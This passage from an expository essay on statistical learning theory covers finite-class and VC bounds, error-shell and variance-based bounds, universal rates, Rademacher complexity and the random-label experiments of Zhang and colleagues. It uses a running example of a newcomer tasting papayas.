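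For yes/no classification with the zero-one loss, uniform convergence holds if and only if the VC dimension is finite. The same condition determines whether any learner can succeed on all distributions with one sample size. Uniform convergence requires (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples, up to constant factors that don't depend on the class, where d is the VC dimension. A class needs at least 2^d members to shatter d inputs, so the VC dimension of a finite class is at most log₂|H|. The class of all labellings of a finite set of inputs reaches this maximum, but the VC dimension of other classes can be far lower.

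### A fourth omission: overlap between hypotheses

The finite-class bound also doesn't depend on how similar the hypotheses are to one another. Suppose the newcomer divides the softness scale into a million steps and considers a threshold at each. Then ln|H| is about 13.8, the same as for a million coin-toss questions, and with 1,000 papayas and δ = 5% the bound gives both classes a margin of 9.4 percentage points.

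The coin-toss questions need about 8.6 of those points. In the simplest case for the thresholds, no papaya is tasty, so the error of a threshold is the share of papayas below it. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) shows that the probability that the observed share exceeds the true one by more than ε at one or more points on the line is at most exp(−2nε²). Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound for a single point chosen in advance, so the margin for all million thresholds is 4.3 points, the same as for one.

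If some papayas are tasty, the newcomer can apply the inequality separately to the mistakes on tasty papayas and the mistakes on the others, and add the results. This gives a margin of 9.4 points, which is no improvement on the finite-class margin for a million thresholds. But it stays at 9.4 points for a trillion thresholds, or infinitely many, while the finite-class margin rises to 12.5 points at a trillion and grows without limit.

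Neighbouring thresholds, like nearly identical networks, share most of their bad samples, and the union bound counts these again for each threshold. This overcounting is easier to see when some threshold is perfect. ERM then returns a threshold between the last tasty papaya and the first one that isn't, and its true error can exceed 5% only if the sample contains none of the 5% of papayas just below the perfect threshold, or none of the 5% just above it. Each of these events has probability at most exp(−0.05n), so 74 papayas are enough for 95% confidence, however many thresholds there are. The finite-class argument requires 337 for a million thresholds.

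The VC dimension accounts for this overlap, since it stays at 1 for the thresholds no matter how finely the scale is divided. A bound based on it still does not depend on the data distribution, the learning algorithm or the particular sample drawn.

### Size and suitability

Two classes of equal size get equal margins, even if one contains an excellent hypothesis and the other contains nothing useful. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with functions whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner sees that an unknown function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to guess where it takes 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers.

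Most people would guess f₁(x) = x, which takes 0 to 0. But f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits equally well, because the added product is zero at all three observed points, and it takes 0 to 9. Expanded modulo 19, f₂ is x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9. Now consider two classes:

- H₁ contains all functions of the form ax + b.
- H₂ contains all functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b.

Each class has 19 × 19 = 361 members. For 100 random draws and δ = 5%, the finite-class margin is 22 percentage points for both classes. But a cubic polynomial modulo 19 has at most three zeros, so no member of H₁ agrees with f₂ on more than three of the 19 inputs. If all inputs are equally likely and the target is f₂, every hypothesis in H₁ is wrong at least 84% of the time, while H₂ contains a perfect one. If the target is f₁, the reverse is true.

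Ebtekar and colleagues took the leading terms of H₂ from a function they had built to fit the data, and the theorem forbids choosing a class that way. But if a learner had happened to fix H₂ before seeing the data, the theorem would have given exactly the same margin as for H₁, however odd that choice might seem.

H₂ is H₁ with x³ − 4x² added to every member. Similarly, for any class of yes/no rules and any fixed function f, we can reverse every rule's predictions on the inputs where f is 1. The new class shatters exactly the same sets of inputs, so its VC dimension is unchanged, however strange f is. Sutherland concludes in the lecture notes that the theory has no objective notion of a simple hypothesis, and can be used only to show that the members of a set are similar enough to one another.

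A learner still has to choose some class. Sutherland's practical answer is that the world is not uniformly random, and experience has shown that some classes work better than others. The notes make fun of a website that takes no free lunch to call "the whole of science into question". The 2026 paper, which Sutherland co-wrote, argues that experience can't be the ultimate justification, because learning which classes work is itself a learning problem, and after any number of past problems, every function remains a logically possible answer to the next one. I see no real conflict, since choosing classes by experience can be reliable without a proof that it must be.

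### An upper bound is not a prediction

For the network with a million parameters in the last section, the finite-class margin was 1,490 percentage points. A bound that loose holds whether the network is wrong on 1% of new examples or on 90%, so a good test result doesn't refute the theorem, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a bad one. Predicting failure would require a lower bound on the error for the actual distribution and the actual procedure. The no-free-lunch theorem gives a lower bound only for some distribution that depends on the learner and on n. Randomly assigned labels are an example, and networks do fail to predict those, but networks are usually trained on other data.

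The margin is easy to mistake for the gap itself because the guarantee adds it to the training error. Valle-Pérez and Louis describe a common reading in which the training error comes from a class that is too simple and the VC term from one that is too rich, so the total should fall and then rise as the class grows. In measurements on large networks, the true error usually keeps falling, or at least does not rise, as parameters are added. This contradicts the reading but not the theorem, which only bounds the gap. Valle-Pérez and Louis do conclude that no bound that uses neither the data nor the procedure can account for the success of such networks, since the VC bound is already optimal among such bounds, up to a constant.

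In answer to a question Sutherland raises, an algorithm with a better upper bound than another isn't necessarily the better algorithm. For example, with 1,000 papayas, the finite-class margin is 7.3 points for a thousand thresholds and 9.4 for a million, but when no papaya is tasty, a margin of 4.3 points is enough for both.

Even knowing the exact size of the largest gap in a class would not tell us how well a particular learner does. In yes/no classification, if a class lacks uniform convergence, every learner fails on some distribution at each sample size. This need not hold in other problems. Ebtekar and colleagues list several, including estimating a mean from incomplete data and some forms of high-dimensional linear regression, in which some hypothesis in the class always has a large gap but a suitable procedure still learns because it does not return that hypothesis.

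## The data distribution

A bound that holds for every distribution must also hold for the one on which the class is hardest to learn. How loose this makes the bound on other distributions depends on how the true errors of the hypotheses are spread out, so it helps to start with a class whose true errors are known.

### Counting hypotheses by their true error

Suppose H contains 1,000 rules. On the newcomer's island, one of them is perfect, ten have a true error of 1%, and the other 989 have a true error of 40%. The newcomer, who doesn't know which is which, tastes n papayas and picks any rule that made no mistakes on them. This is the realizable case, so the faster bound applies. With δ = 5%, the bound is (ln 1,000 + ln 20)/n, or about 9.9/n. After 100 papayas, the bound on the true error is 9.9%.

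No rule in the class has an error near 9.9%. A rule with a 40% error is right about 100 papayas in a row with probability 0.6¹⁰⁰, about 7 in 10²³, so the chance that any of the 989 such rules does this is below 10⁻¹⁹. Each of the ten rules with a 1% error is right about all 100 with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%, so on average three or four of them are. The rule that the newcomer keeps therefore almost certainly has an error of at most 1%. After 1,000 papayas, the bound is 0.99%, but with probability above 99.9% the perfect rule is the only one that has made no mistakes.

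The bound is loose because its proof treats every rule with a true error above ε as if its error were exactly ε. At ε = 9.9%, this gives each such rule a survival probability of 1 in 20,000, but the actual probability for a rule with a true error of 40% is 7 in 10²³.

On another island, the union bound would be nearly tight. If the 999 imperfect rules all had a true error of 9% and made their mistakes independently, there would be about an 8% chance that at least one of them labelled all 100 papayas correctly. The newcomer therefore couldn't rule out an error of 9% at 95% confidence. Since |H| is 1,000 on both islands, a bound that uses only |H|, n and δ has to hold on both, so it can't be much below 9.9% on either.

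Haussler, Kearns and colleagues (1996), in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, keep the union bound but give each hypothesis its own survival probability. They sort the class into *error shells*, where shell j contains the Q_j hypotheses whose true error is exactly ε_j. On average, Q_j(1 − ε_j)ⁿ members of the shell fit all n examples. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits the sample has a true error of at most ε, where ε is the smallest value for which

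Σ Q_j (1 − ε_j)ⁿ ≤ δ, summed over the shells with ε_j > ε.

For the 1,000 rules, this bound is 1% with 20 to 527 papayas and zero with 528 or more. The finite-class bound is 50% with 20 papayas and 1.9% with 528.

### Learning curves with sudden drops

A learning curve shows the true error of the returned hypothesis as the sample grows. The finite-class bounds always give a smooth curve that falls like 1/n or 1/√n. The shell bound can give curves with very different shapes.

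Haussler and colleagues borrow a method from physics to see which. Take a class with N yes/no parameters, which has at most 2^N members, and let the sample grow with it, so that there are α examples per parameter. Write the number of hypotheses with true error ε as exp(N·s(ε)). The average number of them that survive n = αN examples is then

exp(N[s(ε) + α ln(1 − ε)]).

When N is large, this number is enormous if the bracket is positive and practically zero if it is negative. The error bound is therefore the largest ε at which s(ε) is at least −α ln(1 − ε). More data raises the curve −α ln(1 − ε), which lowers the bound. If s(ε) has a hump, the curve eventually rises above it, and the bound drops abruptly.

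Their main example is the Ising perceptron, a rule that gives each of N input numbers a plus or minus sign, adds them up and predicts "yes" if the total is positive. The inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, and the correct rule is one of the 2^N sign patterns. Most patterns share about half their signs with the correct one and are wrong about half the time. The shell bound falls slowly until α, the number of examples per sign, reaches 1.448, then drops from about 25% to zero. For 1,000 signs, the drop comes at roughly 1,450 examples. The finite-class bound is still 48% there, and it needs about 34,600 examples to exclude the best imperfect pattern, which has an error of 2%.

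The shape also depends on the correct rule. Consider rules of the form "yes if features a, b and c are all present", for any subset of 1,000 features, each of which is present half the time. If the correct answer is always "yes", an example rules out every conjunction that includes a feature missing from it, so each example removes about half of the remaining features. With 95% confidence, fifteen examples are enough to leave only the correct rule, while the finite-class bound requires 1,392. With the same class and inputs, if the correct answer is always "no", the bound declines gradually, without a sudden drop.

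The drop can also disappear when the correct pattern lies slightly outside the class. In one version of the perceptron problem, the bound no longer drops suddenly once the best pattern in the class has a true error above about 1.2%.

### A gap between the best hypothesis and the rest

If no hypothesis is perfect, one mistake no longer eliminates anything, and ERM has to compare error counts. Suppose that every hypothesis worse than h*, the best in the class, has a true error at least Δ higher. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, give a short proof that ERM then rarely picks a worse one:

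1. ERM returns a worse hypothesis h only if h makes no more mistakes on the sample than h* does.
2. Their true errors differ by at least Δ. So either the training error of h is at least Δ/2 below its true error, or the training error of h* is at least Δ/2 above its own.
3. By Hoeffding's inequality, any one hypothesis has a training error this far from its true error with probability at most 2exp(−nΔ²/2). By the union bound, the probability that ERM returns a worse hypothesis is at most 2|H|exp(−nΔ²/2).

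Since no error exceeds 100%, the same expression bounds the expected excess error, L(ĥ) − L(h*).

Suppose the best of 1,000 rules has a true error of 10% and all the others have at least 15%. Then 8,478 papayas are enough to find the best rule with 95% confidence, and each additional 1,840 or so divides the probability of failure by ten. With 20,000 papayas, that probability is about 3 in 100 million. The general theorem still allows an excess error of 3.3 percentage points with 20,000 papayas, and halving this would take a total of 80,000.

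The argument uses the same two tools as the general theorem. Setting 2|H|exp(−nΔ²/2) equal to δ and solving for Δ gives exactly 2ε, the theorem's limit on the excess error of ERM. All the improvement comes from the added fact that no hypothesis has an excess error between 0 and Δ.

### Uniform and universal rates

Every finite class has such a gap on every distribution, because a finite list of positive numbers has a smallest member. So on any given distribution, the excess error of ERM falls exponentially. But the worst-case lower bound for the agnostic setting falls only like 1/√n, and no learner can beat it. Both statements are true because they put "for every distribution" in different places:

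- Uniform rate: there is a constant C such that, for every distribution and every n, the expected excess error is at most C/√n.
- Universal rate: for every distribution there are constants C and c > 0 such that, for every n, the expected excess error is at most C·exp(−cn).

In the universal statement, the constants may depend on the distribution, and c shrinks as the gap closes.

Suppose the newcomer must choose between two rules, "every papaya is tasty" and "no papaya is tasty", on an island where 55% are tasty. The rules' error rates differ by 10 points. After tasting 100 papayas, the newcomer picks the wrong rule about 16% of the time, for an average loss of 1.6 points. After 10,000 papayas on the same island, the chance of a wrong choice is below 10⁻²⁰. With a sample of 10,000, a hard island is one where 50.5% of the papayas are tasty. The chance of a wrong choice there is again about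 16%, and the average loss is 0.16 points. A hundred times as much data has cut the worst-case loss by only a factor of ten, as a 1/√n rate implies, although no single island's loss falls at that rate.

In *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020), Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues object to uniform rates because in practice the data source stays fixed while the learner collects more examples. They cite experiments by Cohn and Tesauro from the early 1990s in which error fell much faster than the uniform theory predicts.

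Their paper covers the realizable case and proves that the only possible universal rates are exponential, 1/n and arbitrarily slow. Finite classes have an exponential rate because, if ε is the smallest non-zero true error in the class, the probability that some imperfect hypothesis fits all n examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)ⁿ. Some infinite classes, such as thresholds at whole numbers, also have an exponential rate, but ERM may not reach it. In one of Bousquet and colleagues' examples, a specially built algorithm learns exponentially fast while some versions of ERM are arbitrarily slow.

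Hanneke and Xu (2024) proved in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* that, in the realizable case, ERM has an exponential rate if and only if the class is finite. In *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, Hanneke and Xu (2025) proved the same without assuming a perfect hypothesis. The table gives the rates for yes/no classification.

| Class | Uniform rate, no perfect hypothesis assumed | Universal rate of ERM, no perfect hypothesis assumed | Universal rate of ERM, realizable case |
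|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | 1/√n | exponential | exponential |
| Infinite, finite VC dimension | 1/√n | faster than 1/√n, but possibly only just | 1/n or (ln n)/n |
| Infinite VC dimension | none | arbitrarily slow or worse | arbitrarily slow or worse |

A better learning algorithm doesn't change the first row. Hanneke and Moran show that, without the realizability assumption, finite classes are the only ones that an algorithm can learn at a fully exponential rate. Some infinite classes can be learned at rates arbitrarily close to exponential.

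These results are asymptotic, and for a large class they may apply only at very large sample sizes. The network with one million 32-bit parameters belongs to a finite class, so ERM over that class has an exponential rate. But the gap bound falls below 1 only after 2 ln(2|H|)/Δ² examples, which is about 4.4 billion even with a gap of 10 points. The real gap is presumably far smaller, since two networks that differ in the last bit of one parameter disagree on very few inputs. The exponential rate therefore gives no information about a network trained on 50,000 examples.

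### Low variance and low label noise

Between the uniform rate and the exponential one lies a set of results that need only a little knowledge of the distribution. They replace Hoeffding's inequality with one that Sergei Bernstein proved earlier, which takes the variance σ² of the loss into account:

P(L(h) − L̂(h) > ε) ≤ exp(−nε² / (2σ² + 2ε/3)).

The zero-one loss of a rule with true error p has variance p(1 − p). This is 1/4 for a rule that is wrong half the time and about 0.01 for one that is wrong 1% of the time, so the second rule's training error fluctuates about five times less.

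Haussler and colleagues prove a bound for ERM that has the same effect. Write L* for the lowest true error in the class and c for (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of the returned hypothesis is at most

L* + 2·sqrt(L*·c) + c.

For the team that chose among 1,000 trained models with 10,000 held-out examples, the general theorem allows the winner's true error to be up to 4.6 percentage points higher than the best model's. If the best model's true error, L*, is 1%, this bound reduces the 4.6 points to 0.7, but if L* is 50%, it reduces them only to 4.5. When L* is zero, it becomes the faster 1/n bound for a perfect fit. When L* is 1%, the excess term falls roughly like 1/n for the first 250 examples and like 1/√n after that.

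A high error rate is less of an obstacle when it comes from random mistakes in the labels. Suppose one of the newcomer's 1,000 rules always predicts the taste correctly, but the newcomer records the wrong taste for one papaya in ten, at random. That rule has an error of 10% when measured against the notes, and the bound just given allows an excess of 2.1 percentage points after 10,000 papayas.

A rival rule that disagrees with the right rule on a share d of papayas has excess error x = 0.9d − 0.1d = 0.8d, because the notes agree with the right rule on nine in ten of those papayas. On all other papayas, the two rules make the same mistakes, so their losses are equal. The variance of the difference between their losses is therefore at most d, or x/0.8, which is small when the rival is almost as good as the right rule. Bernstein's inequality, applied to this difference, shows that the rival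 does at least as well on the sample with probability at most exp(−0.26nx). With the union bound over 1,000 rules, the excess error is at most 0.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, and this bound shrinks like 1/n.

When labels are wrong at rate η, the factor 0.8 becomes 1 − 2η. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) gives the corresponding constant, 1/(1 − 2η), for noise whose rate is at most η on every input. At η = 50%, each label is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the argument gives no result.

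This assumption generalizes to the *Bernstein condition*, under which any hypothesis with excess error x disagrees with the best one on at most a fraction B·x^β of the inputs, for some constant B and some β between 0 and 1. *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality* (2019) describes the condition as a measure of how easy the learning problem is. Under it, the excess error of ERM shrinks roughly like n^(−1/(2−β)), as *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions* (2019) reports. This rate is 1/√n at β = 0, where the condition restricts nothing, and 1/n at β = 1, the value that *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) lists for both the realizable case and uniform label noise.

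Intermediate values of β arise when the labels become uncertain near a boundary. Suppose the best rule is a softness threshold, and the chance that a papaya is tasty passes steadily through 50% there. Moving the threshold by a small distance t changes the prediction for a share of papayas proportional to t. The labels of those papayas are close to coin tosses, so the excess error is only proportional to t². In this case β is 1/2 and the rate is n^(−2/3). If instead the chance of tastiness stays at least a fixed distance from 50%, β is 1, a result that *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) credits to Mammen and Tsybakov. *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) adds that the Bernstein condition gives fast rates for other bounded losses too, even when the best rule lies outside the class.

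### Bounds that the learner cannot compute

The shell counts, the gap Δ, the lowest true error L* and the constants B and β all depend on the unknown distribution. A newcomer who has tasted 100 papayas knows that the finite-class bound is 9.9%, but can't tell whether the island is the one with 989 rules at 40% error or the one with 999 rules at 9% error. For this reason, Haussler and colleagues call their theory "descriptive rather than prescriptive". Someone who knows the distribution can use the theory to explain why learning went faster than the finite-class bound guaranteed, but the learner can't use it to certify a result beforehand.

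This problem has partial solutions. Sometimes the learner knows something from outside the sample, such as the error rate of the instrument that produced the labels, and can put it into the bound. Langford and McAllester, in *Computable Shell Decomposition Bounds*, replace the unknown true errors with the training errors of all the hypotheses in the class, so their bound depends on the sample.

Knowing the shells also doesn't help in the no-free-lunch example of the 200 students and their birthdays, because the number of assignments that are wrong about exactly k students is the same whatever the true birthdays are. After 100 draws, the shell bound at 95% confidence is 70%, which is lower than the finite-class bound of more than 100% but still worse than guessing.

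### Predicting the error instead of bounding it

Someone who knows the distribution can calculate the expected error. Suppose the newcomer picks at random among the rules that have made no mistakes, and the ten rules with a 1% error make their mistakes independently. The average true error is then 0.75% after 100 papayas and 0.21% after 300, though the actual error may be higher or lower. This calculation requires specifying how the newcomer chooses, which the bounds for ERM do not.

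Statistical physicists have made such calculations for simple learning problems for decades. For the Ising perceptron, they predict that a learner that picks at random among the perfectly fitting patterns drops to zero error at 1.245 examples per sign, compared with 1.448 in the shell bound. The calculation uses the replica method, which lacks a rigorous justification, but Haussler and colleagues report that it agrees with computer enumerations of all patterns for up to 32 signs.

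In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (April 2026) argue that this approach is beginning to work for neural networks. They call the emerging theory "learning mechanics" and want it to predict averages accurately rather than prove worst-case bounds. Their evidence includes simplified models whose learning can be solved exactly, such as networks without nonlinear steps between the layers, and limits such as infinitely wide networks. It also includes simple empirical laws, such as scaling laws for how performance improves as networks and datasets grow.

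A predicted learning curve, unlike a proved bound, may be wrong, so Simon and colleagues ask that experiments test every major claim and that theorists state where the theory stops applying. They expect it to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, the kind used to prove worst-case lower bounds.

The main difficulty is again the data distribution. We know a network's architecture and training rule exactly, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has found a simple description of realistic data. To predict test error, a theory needs a summary of the data that we can measure and that is sufficient for the prediction. Simon and colleagues still list predicting scaling laws as an open problem.

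## The training sample and the random-label experiment

The shell counts and variances that tighten a bound depend on the unknown distribution. The learner has a sample from that distribution, but the finite-class margin does not depend on the examples in it.

For a sample-dependent bound, the newcomer fixes only a formula in advance, then calculates the number from the tasted papayas. As before, this number is a correct limit on all but a fraction δ of possible samples. The newcomer can no longer use the bound to plan how many papayas to buy, because the number comes only after the tasting. But an easy island usually gives a narrow margin, even if the newcomer didn't know it was easy. The sample may also give a misleading estimate of whatever the formula uses, so part of δ has to cover that risk.

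### The histogram of training errors

To make the shell bound computable, Langford and McAllester estimate the size of each error shell from the training errors of the whole class. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of every h in H is at most the largest q for which

KL(L̂(h)‖q) ≤ (ln(2N(q)) + ln(4n/δ)) / n.

N(q) is the number of hypotheses whose training error lies within w of q, where w = 1/n + sqrt(ln(16n²/δ)/(2n − 1)). For this count, q is rounded up to the next multiple of 1/n. If there are no such hypotheses, the term ln(2N(q)) is set to zero. The left side is KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which measures how surprising a training error of p would be for a hypothesis with true error q. If p is below q, the probability that such a hypothesis has a training error of p or less is at most exp(−n·KL(p‖q)).

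The proof has two steps:

1. Divide the class into n shells by true error and apply the union bound within each shell. This replaces ln|H| with the logarithm of the shell's size, plus ln n because there are n shells.
2. The learner doesn't know the sizes. But with high probability, at least half the members of every shell have a training error within w of the shell's true error, so the shell at q has at most 2N(q) members.

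Suppose a class has 2²⁰⁰ rules, and on 10,000 papayas one rule makes no mistakes while every other rule is wrong on 40% to 60% of them. At 95% confidence, the faster finite-class bound for a perfect fit limits that rule's true error to at most 1.4%. The window w is 3.5 percentage points, so near zero the shell bound counts only the perfect rule, which lowers the limit to 0.14%.

For small classes, the estimate adds more to the bound than it removes. An example is the island where one rule out of 1,000 is perfect, ten have an error of 1% and the rest have 40%. After 1,000 papayas, the finite-class bound for the perfect rule is 0.99%, and the computable shell bound is 1.4%. The term ln(4n/δ) alone is 11.3, more than the ln 1,000 = 6.9 that the method is meant to reduce.

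Using training errors in place of true errors also loosens the bound in a way that more data doesn't fix. Some hypotheses have lower training errors than true errors by luck, so the histogram of training errors is a smeared version of the histogram of true errors. Langford and McAllester sketch an argument that if the class grows along with the sample, and the hypotheses make their mistakes independently, the computable bound stays looser than the one based on true errors. Computing the bound is a bigger problem in practice, because it requires the training error of every hypothesis, and a large class has too many to check. Langford and McAllester suggest estimating the histogram from a random sample of hypotheses.

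### The variance in the sample

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replace the unknown variance in Bernstein's inequality with V̂(h), the variance of the hypothesis's losses on the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in a finite class satisfies

L(h) − L̂(h) ≤ sqrt(2V̂(h) ln(2|H|/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2|H|/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The proof splits the failure probability between two events. In the first, the training error falls too far below the true error, given the true variance. In the second, the sample variance falls too far below the true variance. Maurer and Pontil prove that the true standard deviation exceeds the sample standard deviation by more than sqrt(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)) with probability at most δ. A union bound over H then extends the result to every hypothesis in the class.

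For the team that scored 1,000 models on 10,000 held-out examples, the finite-class margin was 2.3 points for every model. The new margin is 0.7 points for a model with a held-out error of 1%, 1.5 points for one with 8%, and 2.5 points for one with 50%. Maurer and Pontil write that Hoeffding's inequality leaves "a uniformly blurred view of the hypothesis class", whereas the new bound gives more precise error estimates for some hypotheses than for others.

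Maurer and Pontil therefore propose *sample variance penalization*, which returns the hypothesis with the lowest value of L̂(h) + λ·sqrt(V̂(h)/n), where the user chooses λ. With the zero-one loss this rarely changes the choice, because the training error determines the variance and the two rise together below 50%. It can matter with other losses. Suppose one rule always has a loss of 0.5, and another has a loss of 0 or 1 with a mean of 0.51. After 1,000 examples, ERM picks the second, worse rule about a quarter of the time, while the penalized method with λ = 2 picks it about 0.4% of the time. But if the second rule had a mean loss of 0.49, the penalized method would wrongly reject it about nine times in ten. Maurer and Pontil prove that when some best hypothesis has zero variance, the excess error of their method shrinks like 1/n, and they give a case of this kind where the excess error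 of ERM shrinks only like 1/√n.

### Counting label patterns

The sample also shows how often different hypotheses give the same answers. On 1,000 papayas, for example, a million softness thresholds produce at most 1,001 different patterns of answers.

*Empirical Rademacher complexity* measures how rich the class is on the actual inputs. Write yes/no predictions as +1 and −1, and let σ₁, …, σₙ be fair coin tosses that are also +1 or −1. Then

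R̂(H) = E_σ[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ].

The inputs are fixed, and the expectation is over the coin tosses alone. The average inside the brackets is 1 if h matches every toss and 0 if it matches half of them. So R̂(H) is 0 for a single fixed rule and 1 for a class that can produce every pattern on these inputs. For the zero-one loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

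L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + R̂(H) + 3·sqrt(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

A low training error is weak evidence if the class could have fitted coin tosses nearly as well.

*Massart's lemma* connects this to counting. If the class produces N different patterns on the inputs, then R̂(H) ≤ sqrt(2 ln N / n). The proof resembles that of Hoeffding's inequality:

1. For one pattern, the sum Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) is a sum of n fair ±1 tosses, so for any λ > 0 the mean of exp(λ × sum) is at most exp(nλ²/2).
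2. The exponential of the largest sum is at most the total of the exponentials over all N patterns, so its mean is at most N·exp(nλ²/2).
3. The exponential of a mean is at most the mean of the exponential. Taking logarithms, the mean of the largest sum is at most (ln N)/λ + nλ/2.
4. Setting λ = sqrt(2 ln N / n) makes this sqrt(2n ln N), and dividing by n gives the lemma.

The coin-toss argument doubles the leading term, so the new bound can beat the finite-class bound only if N is below the fourth root of |H|. For the million thresholds and 1,000 papayas, it gives a margin of 24.6 points, much worse than the finite-class margin of 9.4. But it can be much better for bigger classes. Suppose the network with a million parameters gives yes/no answers, and its 50,000 training examples contain only 1,024 different inputs. Then there are at most 2^1,024 patterns, and the bound on the gap is 19 points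 instead of 1,490.

If all 50,000 inputs differ, there may be as many as 2^50,000 label patterns, and Massart's lemma gives only R̂(H) ≤ 1.18, which is uninformative because R̂(H) can't exceed 1. The true complexity could still be far lower if networks can't produce most of those patterns. One way to check is to train a network on random labels and see whether it can fit them.

### Networks that fit random labels

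Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran this test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They made a copy of the training set with a random class as every label, so a photograph of a dog might be labelled "airplane". They trained the same architectures on both versions using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the loss on small batches of examples. They didn't retune the step sizes or other settings for the random labels. The table shows accuracies without explicit regularization (measures added to discourage overfitting).

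| Network | Parameters | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

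For the Inception network, the generalization gap rises from 14 points with true labels to 90 points with random ones. With random labels, the network still fits the training set perfectly, but its test accuracy is about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. Training took longer on random labels, but only by a small constant factor.

ImageNet is much harder to memorize, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network without regularization reached 99.53% training accuracy and 59.80% test accuracy on the true labels. Trained on random labels, it still reached 95.20% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

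Zhang and colleagues also randomized only part of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the corruption increased. The networks also fitted images of pure noise, and did so faster than they fitted real photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images are further apart than photographs of the same kind of object.

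A theorem in the same paper shows that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on any n distinct inputs of d numbers each. For the CIFAR-10 training set, that is about 103,000 weights. The proof projects the inputs onto a line so that they land at n different points. It uses n hidden units, each of which outputs zero up to a threshold and rises from there, with one threshold just before each point. The first unit's weight sets the output at the first point. The second unit is still zero there, so its weight can set the output at the second point without changing the first, and so on. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, while the experiments show that SGD finds them.

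In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, regularization improved test accuracy, but the networks generalized without it, and it did not reliably prevent memorization. On CIFAR-10 with true labels, the Inception network classified 89.05% of test images correctly with random cropping of the images and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and 85.75% without them. The difference was larger on ImageNet, where accuracy was 77.84% with cropping and similar alterations of the images, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), 72.95% with altered images alone, and 59.80% with none of these. Even 59.80% is far above chance with 1,000 classes. With dropout and weight decay on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of its random labels. AlexNet, however, failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels with weight decay on.

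### What the experiment rules out

The argument against the traditional bounds applies to any distribution-free bound on the generalization gap that does not use the labels. The value of such a bound depends at most on the hypothesis class, the training procedure, the inputs, n and δ.

1. Zhang and colleagues kept all of these the same and changed only the labels. The bound therefore has the same value in both runs. Call it B.
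2. The randomly labelled images are also a sample from a distribution, one in which the label has nothing to do with the image. A distribution-free bound has to hold there too.
3. With random labels, the Inception network's gap was 90 points. Unless the sample was one of the unlucky fraction δ, B is at least 90 points.
4. B is then at least 90 points for the true labels as well, where the gap was 14 points.

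A bound that doesn't depend on the labels therefore can't explain why the gap was small with the true labels. The finite-class bound and the VC bound use neither labels nor inputs. The bound based on empirical Rademacher complexity uses the inputs but replaces the labels with coin tosses. Zhang and colleagues infer that this complexity is close to 1 for these networks, although they trained the networks on ten classes and the definition is for two. Uniform stability can't explain the small gap either, because it is a property of the training procedure alone and doesn't depend on the labels.

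The random-label experiment showed that ordinary training can reach a gap of about 90 points between training and test error, which is the largest gap in the class. A bound that ignores the labels must allow for this gap, so a more careful count of what networks can do cannot bring its margin much below 90 points. The finite-class margin for networks of this size was already far above 100 points, but before 2016 this could have been mostly slack from the union bound.

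None of this refutes the theorems or shows that a network memorizes true labels the way it memorizes random ones. Step 2 doesn't apply to a bound that assumes something about the labels, such as a low rate of label noise, because that bound doesn't have to cover the random-label run. In that case, the explanation comes from the assumption about the labels.

The empirical Bernstein bound depends on the labels through the training error and the sample variance, but it gives the same useless number for both runs because the Inception network has zero training error, and therefore zero sample variance, in each. The computable shell bound could in principle differ between the runs, because it depends on the training errors of all the networks in the class, including those that training never finds, but nobody can compute it for a class of this size.

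Zhang and colleagues turned the experiment into a general test for measures of generalization when they republished the article as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021). A measure that has the same value on natural and randomized data can't be a good one. Passing the test proves little, though. Training time, for instance, differs between the two runs, but that difference alone gives no limit on the test error.

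### The same behaviour without a neural network

The 2016 paper also gave some evidence that the puzzle is not peculiar to neural networks. A Gaussian kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between images, fitted the true CIFAR-10 training labels exactly with no regularization and still got 54% of the test images right. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) develops this point much further and argues that older theory can describe such behaviour if it gives some hypotheses more weight than others.

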